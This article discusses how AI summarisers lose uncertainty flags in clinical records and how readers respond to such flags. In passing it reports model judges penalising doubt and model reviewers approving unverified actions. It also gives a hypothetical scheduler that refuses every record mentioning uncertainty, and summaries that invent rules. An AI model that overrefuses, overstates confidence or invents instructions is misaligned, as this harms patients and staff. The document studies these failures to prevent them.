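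*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) measures inherited uncertainty with entropy instead. It splits a decision's uncertainty into the part that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed and the part that arises because those decisions could have gone differently. Under the 20 mg rule for blood tests, the scheduling program's decision is certain once it has a dose, so the decision's own entropy is 0. But if the dose is equally likely to be 5 or 50 mg, a blood test is as likely as not, so the total entropy is one bit, all of it inherited.

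Calculating this exactly would mean following every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp runs the task ten times by default and samples ten possible decisions at each step. The more the alternatives at one step differ from the decision taken there, the more uncertainty it assigns to the next step. It measures this difference by comparing the decisions' text, which would work badly for a dose because "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by only one character.

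On tasks that involved operating a Linux computer, UProp had an average AUC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best method that scored each step alone and averaged the results. On multi-step questions, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model. All five models, including GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. The method also takes a lot of compute because it requires repeated sampling.

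An agent's latest step doesn't always depend on the previous one. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the recent steps it appears to depend on, for example because it repeats an action or responds to an error message. The paper's method, RUPA, takes a weighted average of the risk at the linked steps, blends in a running average of past risk, and adds the current step's uncertainty.

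RUPA had the best average AUC for each of the six open models in the study, although UProp beat it on one benchmark for two of them. For MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA's AUC was 0.718, compared with 0.666 for the entropy of the model's own output. It fell to 0.689 without the inherited risk, and to 0.681 when the researchers linked steps at random, so it matters which steps the method connects. When Qwen3.5-27B used RUPA's scores to choose the least risky of several candidate actions at each step, it completed 21.3% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 10.5% when it chose at random.

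RUPA reduces the weight of a linked step by a fifth for each step further back. That makes sense for a mistake that the agent has probably corrected or left behind, but an unreadable dose is just as doubtful after 20 steps as after one.

All three methods produce only a score, so the full record of the gap still has to travel with it.

### When an agent summarises its own history

An agent can lose a flag without passing its work to anyone else. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks often replaces the older part of the agent's history with a summary. This is called context compaction, and it works like a handoff from the agent to itself. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless the software keeps the old history somewhere the agent can search.

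Suppose a receptionist asks an agent to process a stack of letters and not to book anyone whose dose is unconfirmed. The agent notes that one patient's dose could be 5 or 50 mg. A hundred letters later, the software compacts the history, and that patient's entry becomes "50 mg, ready to book". The summary has lost both the instruction and the flag, and losing either one could lead to a wrong booking. Without the flag, the agent wouldn't know that the instruction applied to this patient, and it might not know to wait if the instruction were missing.

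A test of whether agents still follow instructions after compaction gives only indirect evidence about whether flags survive. An instruction usually applies to the whole task, so a summariser has good reason to keep it. A flag belongs to one value among hundreds and can easily look like a detail. Flags may therefore survive less often than instructions, but this is a guess. A developer would have to count the two separately to find out.

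A summary can also add a rule that nobody gave. If the receptionist once said that one patient's dose was fine, the summary might turn this into a rule that doses from that ward need no confirmation. The agent can't tell that rule from a real instruction because it no longer has the original conversation. The software can prevent much of this by keeping the receptionist's instructions and the open flags word for word and summarising only the rest.

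### How quickly flags disappear

If each handoff keeps a flag with probability q, and losses are independent, the expected share of flags that survive n handoffs is qⁿ. With five handoffs that each keep 80%, this is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Kept at each handoff | After 2 handoffs | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

At least one flag is more likely to be lost when a letter has several. If the dose, the allergies and the follow-up date are each flagged, and each flag independently has an 80% chance of surviving each handoff, all three survive five handoffs only about 4% of the time.

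Real losses need not be independent, and the same average can produce very different results. Suppose four handoffs keep every flag, but the fifth uses a form with no space for them. The average across the five handoffs is still 80%, but no flags reach the end. A practice in this position should fix the form, because improving the other four steps would not help.

Losses can also be concentrated in certain flags. For example, if one flag in five is an unusual phrase that the first model always drops, and the rest are status codes that every program copies, then 80% of flags survive the first handoff and all the later ones. Using the same model at every step could produce a similar pattern, since wording that survives the first rewrite may well survive the next.

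In Belem and colleagues' tests of repeated rewriting, Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had independently changed sentences at the same rate, the total would have reached 67%, and if all the changes had happened in the first paraphrase, it would have stayed at 20%. The evidence doesn't fit either pattern very well.

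### Getting flags to the end of the chain

The simple model gives a rough comparison of the remedies, assuming that each rewrite keeps 80% of flags and that a final check against the original letter restores 90% of the lost ones.

| Arrangement | Flags that reach the last reader |
|---|---|
| Five rewrites in a row | 33% |
| Two rewrites in a row | 64% |
| One rewrite, straight from the letter | 80% |
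| Five rewrites, then a check against the letter | 93% |
| Code copies the flags beside the text | Nearly all, if every program passes them on |

Passing flags separately from the text works best because it doesn't depend on a model's choice of words. The summariser creates a structured record of the flags once, and every later program forwards it unchanged, however often the models rewrite the summary. Each flag needs an identifier that ties it to a claim. Otherwise, if a later summary shortens "50 mg daily" to "started treatment", nobody will know what the flag refers to.

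The hospital also needs a way to close flags. If the ward confirms that the dose is 5 mg, the program should record the answer and who gave it, so that the next reader doesn't ring the ward again. A model shouldn't be able to close a flag just by writing a confident sentence. A flag that quotes the letter may include the patient's name, so the sanitiser has to process the flags as well as the text.

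Some programs accept only plain text and discard anything attached to it. Before text enters such a program, code should write the most important flags into the text itself, such as "Dose unreadable: 5 or 50 mg", and the program that receives the output should check that they are still there. A missing set of flags should count as a fault, because it could otherwise be mistaken for a record with no uncertainties.

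If the source stays retrievable, a later reader can recover a lost flag or find a gap that nobody flagged. But the reader needs a reason to look. Someone who sees a plain "50 mg" can't tell that the scan has a smudge, so they might not open the original letter even if it's easy to reach. For doses and allergies, the program could open the relevant part of the letter automatically before anyone acts on the value. Readers who aren't allowed to see the patient's name would need a sanitised copy.

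Reducing the number of rewrites is often the easiest change. If five programs need information from the letter, each can work from the letter itself instead of from the previous program's summary, so every reader is one rewrite away from the source. However, each program then has to process the whole letter, and two programs may read the smudge differently. The letter also doesn't include anything the hospital has learned since, such as the ward's answer about the dose, so each program also needs the current list of flags.

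## Why readers ignore flags, and what makes them act

A flag can survive every handoff and still not change what the downstream reader does. Uptake is the share of delivered flags that change what the reader does, and it is often low in hospitals. Prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions for more than two decades, and in most studies doctors overrode more than half of the warnings. Those warnings are about the treatment, not the reliability of a summary, so they are only a rough guide to how people would respond to a flag on the smudged dose.

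That flag can fail at four points:

| Failure | A receptionist | A scheduling program or model | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen | The second possible dose is behind a link | The program reads the value and skips the status | Show both doses, and make the program read the status first |
| Not understood | "Unresolved" could refer to the scan or to the doctor's decision | The program doesn't recognise the code "illegible" | Give a specific reason, and treat unknown codes as a reason to stop |
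| Not believed | The last ten flags were false alarms | The model assumes 50 mg because it is the usual dose | Send fewer false flags, and show the smudge |
| Believed, but not acted on | There is no phone number, or the receptionist thinks the doctor will ring | The program logs a warning and books the visit | Assign the task to someone and hold the booking |

Hospitals mostly record only whether the doctor changed the prescription. If a doctor goes ahead despite an alert, researchers count an override, which could result from any of the four failures or from good judgement.

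### Justified and harmful overrides

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The table gives the range across individual studies for four types of alert. (Some of these ranges differ from those in the review's text, which don't always match its own list of studies.)

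| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Doctors usually had a good reason to override an allergy alert, such as the patient having taken the drug before without a reaction, so most of those alerts wasted their time. But in three of the four studies that judged overrides of kidney alerts, reviewers accepted fewer than a third. All five studies that looked at adverse drug events reported that inappropriate overrides increased them. Hospitals should probably remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why doctors dismiss the kidney ones, but a hospital that saw only the override rates might treat both kinds the same way.

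The judgements of whether overrides were appropriate are less reliable than they seem. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but each study wrote its own criteria, which may explain part of the range from 0% to 84% for drug interactions. Many of the accepted reasons were promises to act later. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. In 33% of those overrides the doctor said they would monitor the patient, and in 27% that they would adjust the dose if a reaction occurred. If the doctors kept these promises, many of the overridden alerts still changed the patient's care.

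Overriding the flag on the smudged dose is justified if the reader has other evidence that settles the question, such as a pharmacy record showing 5 mg tablets, or if the next step would be the same at either dose. It is harmful if the reader picks 50 mg because most patients take that dose.

A trial shows that readers can also respond to a flag without dealing with the problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) gave 52 clinicians in Kenya a tool that checked their notes during consultations, while 51 others worked as usual. The tool ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and showed green, yellow or red depending on how serious a problem it found. Clinicians could ignore it. A panel of family doctors then reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts.

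The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. Anyone measuring only the override rate would have counted those decisions as successes. Similarly, a receptionist who deletes the doubtful dose but never rings the ward has reacted to the flag but has still left the patient without a dose.

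The tool improved the clinicians' notes, but the trial found no statistically significant difference in how often treatment failed. In a related study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), clinicians changed nothing in 62% of encounters after a model gave advice. In some of those encounters there may have been nothing to change, so the figure doesn't show how often clinicians ignored the advice.

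### Is it alert fatigue?

The usual explanation for overrides is alert fatigue, in which people get so many alerts that they stop paying attention. This is plausible but hard to test. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) notes that researchers have often inferred fatigue from the overrides themselves, which makes the explanation circular. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that people may instead override an alert because it is a duplicate or a known exception.

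Some studies do find that clinicians who get more alerts override more of them. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, one of the kidney studies in the 2020 review, prescribers with more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for everyone else. But doctors who see many patients with long-term kidney disease would get more alerts and may also have more reasons to dismiss them. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), British nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than those with fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' self-reports.

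Lack of time is probably part of why readers ignore flags. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites earlier research in which one health system's inpatient staff saw 53,106 pop-up alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them, or just under five seconds each. In five seconds, a receptionist could read "Dose unreadable: 5 or 50 mg" but couldn't open the scan and judge the smudged number.

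Forcing people to pay attention doesn't always change their decision, though. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where a doctor who wanted to override an alert had to phone a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. The pharmacist explained the danger during the call. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, even though they must have seen them.

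Belief seems to matter more in some cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) looked at 2,361 alerts about common anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken this type of drug before. The published counts imply that they overrode 37 of the other 949, or about 4%. Doctors evidently respond to alerts that give them new information, but give more weight to a patient's own history when there is one. Specialty could explain part of the gap, since emergency doctors overrode 4% of their alerts, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%.

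A reader may also accept the warning but leave the work to someone else. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), family doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients and put off another 14.6% until the next visit. Their most common reason for overriding an alert was that they would measure the blood pressure again. In written comments, some said the decision belonged to another doctor. Some alerts give the reader no way to act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists a suicide-risk alert that was meant to prompt nurses to make a referral but gave them no way to make one. It also went off because of old diagnoses such as depression, regardless of why the patient had come in.

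### Errors that doctors miss without a specific flag

A hospital could skip individual flags and have a doctor check every summary. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial of this at a children's emergency department. The trial compared 59 discharge documents that staff assembled from templates with 58 drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing.

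The doctors removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions, but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations. These numbers are small, and reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in the final medical records. The difference still makes sense, because an invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, whereas a wrong expansion is a real medical term in a place where the doctor expects one. If a letter contains "MS", which could mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), the summariser should keep "MS" beside its expansion, and flag the choice if the letter doesn't make clear which is meant.

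Less experienced reviewers may miss more errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a study in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries, while senior doctors found more inaccuracies in those drafts. The hospital has since linked each fact in a summary to its source. The links speed up checking for reviewers who already doubt a fact, but don't prompt others to doubt it.

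### Hedges and people's reliance on AI answers

People become more careful when a model's answers are marked as uncertain, at least in experiments. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People may read the impersonal wording as a comment on the subject rather than on the answer.

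Without such cues, people tend to trust models too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read a model's usual explanation overestimated how likely its answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

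Both experiments used models or model-like answers that are now dated, but people's reactions to a hedge may change more slowly than the models do. A bigger problem is that the participants were there to judge answers, whereas a receptionist has patients waiting and may see the same hedge on dozens of letters a day. The experiments support using clear wording, but they don't show how many flags a practice's staff will act on after six months.

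### Models as readers

A second model doesn't get tired, but it can still misjudge a flag. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that model reviewers became more willing to approve an action when an "unverified" label was lost, and that some ignored the label when it was present. More encouragingly, Shi and colleagues found that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in the models that received it.

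Retractions are a natural test, because a retraction notice is a flag on an entire paper. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini assess 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and most of the articles received high scores. The model is old and had to know about each retraction already, so the result is closer to a missing flag than an ignored one. The practical answer is to look up the paper's status in a database and put any notice beside the claim. This test doesn't show whether a model would then give the notice enough weight.

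Models that grade other models' work can discourage flags. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on answers with and without wording that expressed confidence or doubt. All the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against such wording, especially when it expressed doubt. A developer who uses a judge like this to choose between two summarisers could end up with the one that drops "possible". It would be safer to show the judge the original letter and ask whether the summary expresses the same amount of doubt, though that would need testing too.

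All this makes it risky to let a model decide whether a flag matters. Ordinary code can block the booking whenever the dose has the status "unresolved", however the model interprets the wording. The model can still help, for example by explaining the problem to the receptionist or drafting the question for the ward.

### Sending fewer and more specific flags

The obvious way to stop readers ignoring flags is to remove the useless ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that doctors dismiss real warnings too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. In some hospitals, staff had switched alarms off on purpose, so even accurate ones could have no effect.

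*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Doctors' acceptance improved after the centre cut the number of alerts by 75%, but acceptance can rise without anyone paying more attention. If doctors already acted on the roughly four important alerts per admission and no others, they accepted 8% of the 48. Cutting the total to 12 while keeping those four would raise acceptance to about 32%, even if doctors did nothing differently. Anyone who removes flags should therefore count how many important ones people act on, as well as the percentage of all flags they accept.

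Some of the flags this remedy removes would have been right. Most flags from a useful detector can be false, so a practice that removes every type of flag with a poor hit rate may lose warnings about rare but dangerous errors. It could instead keep the doubtful flags in the record without interrupting anyone.

Removing unimportant flags doesn't guarantee that readers will accept the rest. The alerts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already been screened this way, and doctors still accepted only 40%. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, but the sample came from the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so it doesn't describe doctors in general.

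A specific reason should help with flags that people don't understand or believe. A receptionist can check "the second digit is smudged" at a glance, but can't tell from "low confidence" what to check. The genetic alerts indirectly support this, since they concerned a known fact about the patient and doctors accepted 63% of them. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to specific or vague versions, so the wording may have had little effect on the acceptance rate.

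Specific reasons take more work to produce, and they can be wrong. If the summariser reports a smudge when the problem is a missing page, the receptionist may get a cleaner copy of page one and not look for the missing page.

### Requiring a response, sending items for review, and blocking

The clearest figures on stronger remedies come from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 123,914 prescriptions that broke the hospital's prescribing rules in 2024. The software handled them at three levels.

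| What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The differences are very large, but the hospital didn't assign the levels at random. It probably saved the strictest level for the clearest mistakes, which doctors would have been more willing to correct anyway. One rule also strongly affects the results, because over a third of all the prescriptions the system stopped had the wrong dose of a single nasal spray, mostly for children. Still, the type of mistake is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1% and 54%, so a notice that requires no action seems a poor choice for flagging a dangerous gap in a text.

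These figures measure compliance with the rules, not benefit to patients. A blocked prescription may have been right for that patient, and a hospital that blocks more prescriptions will also block more appropriate ones. Requiring a reason is less restrictive because doctors can still prescribe, but it takes up their time and often changes nothing. Of the 25,844 prescriptions with a written reason, 97% went ahead. Many of those reasons may have been good, but a practice would have to read some to find out, because people can type anything to continue.

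The hospital also routed some disputed prescriptions to a pharmacist. If a pharmacist was online and the doctor gave a reason for going ahead, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond. If they didn't, the system issued the prescription. This route handled 1,384 prescriptions, about 1% of the total. The pharmacist ran out of time on 295, and 221 of those went out. Pharmacists objected to 220. Doctors rejected the objection in 60 cases, and 58 of those prescriptions went out.

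A review step like this can look safe in a diagram but do very little. Its main weakness is that the booking goes ahead by default, so a pharmacist who is too busy to reply has the same effect as one who approves. If a dose is unreadable and the pharmacist doesn't reply, the booking should stay on hold and the question should go to someone else. This is more demanding, because someone has to be available to answer.

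Sending whole documents for review would take even more staff time. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) compared doctors who edited a model's drafts with doctors who wrote from scratch in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. With the drafts, discharge summaries took about 59 seconds less and referral letters about 53 seconds more, and neither difference was statistically significant. The unedited drafts were of lower quality than both the edited drafts and the documents written from scratch. Only 17 doctors took part, and the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is old. But a practice that expects staff to check every field can't assume the summariser will save them time, which is a good argument for sending only the unresolved fields to a person.

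The evidence for all of these remedies is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that support for graded alerts and required reasons comes from single-site studies. A practice that copies the Shanghai levels should expect the same general pattern but not the same percentages.

### When readers become too cautious

Strong remedies can teach readers to reject anything flagged. With the detector described earlier, a receptionist who deleted every flagged field would remove 95 correct values to get rid of 40 wrong ones. Automatically following an alert's advice is no better. In the Kenyan trial, the panel judged 4.2% of the red-alert advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who always followed it would sometimes have made a patient's care worse.

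The same can happen with models. Suppose a developer instructs a scheduling model to refuse any record that contains uncertainty. It would refuse "possible pneumonia", even though the summariser copied the diagnosis correctly and the doctor wants the follow-up visit because the diagnosis is uncertain. It would also refuse "no known allergies" if it took "known" for a hedge. Only the status field should trigger a refusal, so that the model refuses records because of the summariser's doubt, not the doctor's.

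It also helps to give readers a quick way to confirm that a flagged value is right. Receptionists who can only delete the value or ignore the flag will delete some correct values out of caution and leave some wrong ones in when they are rushed. An option such as "checked against the letter, value correct" lets them keep the value and close the flag.

### Stopping the scheduling program

Because doses above 20 mg require a blood test before the visit, the scheduling program can't ignore an "unresolved" dose of 5 or 50 mg. It should work through these steps:

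| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the status | The dose is "unresolved", so the program doesn't use any number in the value field |
| Try both doses | 5 mg needs no blood test and 50 mg does, so the program can't choose a booking |
| Hold | The program blocks this booking but leaves the rest of the record available |
| Assign | The receptionist gets "Dose unreadable: 5 or 50 mg. Ring the ward", with the phone number and a picture of the smudge |
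| Escalate | If nobody has resolved it after two hours, the task moves to the duty pharmacist and the hold stays on |
| Release | The program stores the confirmed dose with the name of the person who gave it, then applies the 20 mg rule |

This covers all four failures. The receptionist can't miss the flag, because the booking won't go through without an answer. The message gives the reason, the picture makes it believable, and the phone number gives the receptionist a way to act on it. The receptionist should be able to enter 5 mg, 50 mg, another dose or "the ward doesn't know", but not close the message without answering.

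If the scheduler is a language model, code has to enforce the hold. The simplest way is to disable the booking tool for that patient until the dose has the status "read" or a person has confirmed it. An instruction such as "do not book if the dose is unclear" would leave the decision to the model, which might treat 50 mg as clear enough.

A hold is worth the delay only if guessing would cost more. If a guessed dose has an even chance of being wrong, and a wrong dose costs £2,000, the expected loss from guessing is £1,000. If each day's delay costs £30, the practice could wait about a month before guessing became cheaper. A wrong room number costs £10, so the expected loss at the same odds is £5, and the program should let that booking through with a note. These costs are invented, and delay can be far more dangerous than £30 a day suggests for a patient who needs the drug today. For that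 patient, the two-hour limit should be much shorter, and the first call should go to a clinician.

Someone also needs the authority to release the hold when the ward can't answer. A doctor might examine the patient, look at earlier prescriptions and decide on 5 mg. The program should accept that decision but ask the doctor to enter the dose and the evidence for it, instead of just clicking "override". The next reader can then see that a doctor chose the dose and why, and won't mistake it for what the letter said.

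## Testing the whole chain

Holding a booking protects the patient only if an earlier program noticed the smudge and its flag arrived. To measure how often the whole chain works, a practice can plant known gaps in realistic letters, run the letters through every program and count how many lead to the right action. The test should use a separate copy of the system so no real patient gets a wrong booking. The receptionist should not know which letters are tests, because people who expect a planted error look harder than usual.

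### Planting the gaps

Each planted letter needs a counterpart that is identical except for the gap. The tester should also decide on the right response before running the test.

| Gap | Planted letter | Matched letter | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is unsure | "Possible pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" | Treat the diagnosis as open |
| The source is silent | Nothing on allergies | "No known allergies" | Ask the patient |
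| The source is unreadable | Smudged dose | Clear dose | Hold the booking and ring the ward |
| The source contradicts itself | Two weeks, then six | Six weeks both times | Ask the doctor |
| Something was left unread | Page 2 withheld from the summariser | Both pages supplied | Get page 2 |
| The summariser erred | Code changes 5 mg to 50 mg in the summary | Summary left alone | Compare the dose with the letter |

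For the first row, *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (2025) provides a template. Its 3,114 pairs of sentences differ systematically only in a marker of certainty, such as "must" or "might", so a change in the result is unlikely to come from the subject matter.

The last row needs a different method, because nobody can plant a summariser's error in the source. *RITE* (2026), a test for shopping agents, changes one value as it passes between steps but keeps the original records intact, so an agent that looks the value up again gets the right one. This measures how well later steps catch errors, but not how often the summariser makes them. Measuring that requires comparing a random sample of ordinary summaries with their letters.

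Planted gaps can be too easy to find. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for auditing AI agents, including methods that look for permissions an agent doesn't need. In one of its six data sources, the permission the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule based only on position found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm. Similarly, if a practice makes every smudge with the same blurring tool, a summariser might recognise that tool's blur and still miss a coffee stain.

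Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real agent runs, but they don't treat the results as evidence. In their first attempt, the editing left a marker that revealed every fault. They now require, among other things, that no trivial rule can find the faults and that people confirm the faults are real. A practice could apply the first requirement by checking whether something irrelevant, such as the file's creation date, separates the planted letters from the matched ones. It should also include smudges of varying severity.

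### Counting what gets through

Detection is the share of planted gaps that receive a correct flag. Survival is the share of those flags that reach the reader still attached to the right claim. Multiplying both by uptake gives the share of planted gaps that the reader acts on. If detection is 70%, survival 60% and uptake 50%, then:

share acted on = 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.21

Out of 100 planted gaps, 70 get a flag, 42 of the flags reach the reader, and 21 change what the reader does. None of the three rates looks disastrous, but the chain fails on 79 gaps. The usual 95% interval for 21 out of 100 is:

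0.21 ± 1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 100) = 0.21 ± 0.08

The true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Dividing the 100 gaps among six kinds makes each result much less certain. If the reader acts on 4 of 17 unreadable doses, for example, the interval runs from about 10% to 47%. Even if the reader makes no mistakes on 100 doses, the true failure rate could still be 3%, so the most dangerous fields need the most test letters.

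The tester should record what happened at every handoff. *Maat* (2026), a system that checks work passed between agents, logs which program produced the output, which one would have received it, and which rule caught the problem. With a log like this, the practice could find where the 28 flags disappeared. *Maat* also separates defects that an agent repairs by itself from defects that nobody catches. If a program finds the right dose in the pharmacy record and closes the flag, the tester shouldn't count that flag as lost.

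The matched letters show how often the chain raises a false alarm. Without them, a summariser that flagged every field would get a perfect detection score. Suppose a summariser flags 70 of 100 planted letters and 8 of 100 matched ones. About 90% of the flags in the test are right, but only because half the letters have a gap. If only one real letter in 20 had a gap, about 32% of the flags would be right. The practice should also count how many matched letters led to an unnecessary hold or phone call, since these take up staff time.

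### Which stage to repair first

The cheapest improvement may not be at the weakest stage. The table starts from 21 gaps acted on per 100 and uses invented costs.

| Repair | Improvement | Gaps acted on | Cost | Cost per extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second reader for scans | Detection, 70% to 85% | 25.5 | £9,000 | £2,000 |
| Have code carry the flags | Survival, 60% to 98% | 34.3 | £4,000 | £300 |
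| Hold bookings until someone answers | Uptake, 50% to 90% | 37.8 | £12,000 | £710 |

Holding bookings helps most, but having code carry the flags is better value, so the practice should do that first. Holding bookings then costs less, at about £440 per extra gap acted on, because more flags reach that step. With both in place, the chain acts on about 62 gaps. The second reader for scans then costs £680 per extra gap instead of £2,000, so a repair that looks poor value now may be worth buying later.

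This calculation assumes that improving one stage leaves the others unchanged. If readers get many more flags, they may act on a smaller share of them, so the practice should repeat the test after each repair. It should also weight the gaps by the harm they could do.

### Testing whether the flag makes a difference

A receptionist who rings the ward after seeing a flag might have rung anyway. A paired test checks whether the flag changed the decision by presenting the same claim with and without the flag and comparing the results. For example, a scheduling model could process 100 records twice, once with a flag on the dose and once without.

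| | Held without the flag | Booked without the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Held with the flag | 10 | 30 |
| Booked with the flag | 6 | 54 |

The model held 40 bookings with the flag and 16 without it, so the flag raised the share of holds by 24 percentage points. Simply counting the holds on flagged records would have put uptake at 40%. The 95% interval for a paired difference depends on the 36 records where the decision changed:

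0.24 ± 1.96 × √(30 + 6 − 24² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 0.24 ± 0.11

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) proposes setting the smallest difference that matters before looking at the results, and requiring the whole interval to lie above it. Here the interval runs from 13 to 35 points. The flag would pass if the practice had set a minimum of 10 points. If it had set a minimum of 20, the result would be inconclusive, which doesn't mean the flag has no effect.

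People may remember a letter they have already seen, so a receptionist should get only one version of each. The tester can randomly choose which receptionists see the flag, though this takes more letters to reach the same precision.

The test also needs to include correct values that are flagged as uncertain. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open models continue partly written solutions to maths problems. Theron kept the reasoning fixed and set the stated confidence to either 95% or 10%. When the last step was wrong, the 10% figure increased the share of solutions that recovered by 3.7 to 22.5 points. When the step was right, it reduced the share solved by up to 22.8 points, because the models abandoned good reasoning. Both versions stated a confidence figure, so the effect didn't come merely from adding one.

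Without this intervention, the models gave almost no warning. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence was still at least 95%. They were old models with at most 14.7 billion parameters, so the percentages probably don't apply to a current scheduler. The results still show why a practice needs to test detection and uptake separately, since a model can respond to a flag that it would not have raised itself.

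### Testing whether the summary changes the decision

A summary can also change a decision without losing any particular flag. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested this with 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from large US companies. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each full text was bearish, neutral or bullish about the company, then did the same with a summary about 4% as long. (An earlier paper, *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025), similarly looked at how market commentaries written by GPT-4o influenced decisions.)

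The main measure is the flip rate, the share of documents where the most likely verdict changes. A second measure, total variation distance, picks up smaller shifts:

distance = ½ × sum over verdicts of |probability from summary − probability from source|

If the full text gives probabilities of 60% bullish, 30% neutral and 10% bearish, and the summary gives 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance between them is 0.1 but the verdict is still bullish.

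Models sometimes change their minds when they reread the same text, so the researchers measured that first.

| What the model read | Filings flipped | Calls flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary by GPT-5.4 mini | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary told to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better-supported of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

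Summarising, rather than random variation, therefore caused most of the flips from the plain summaries. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When the researchers added missing context back to summaries that had flipped a filing's verdict, 37% of the verdicts returned to the original. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored only 16% to 19%, so extra length can't explain most of the recovery.

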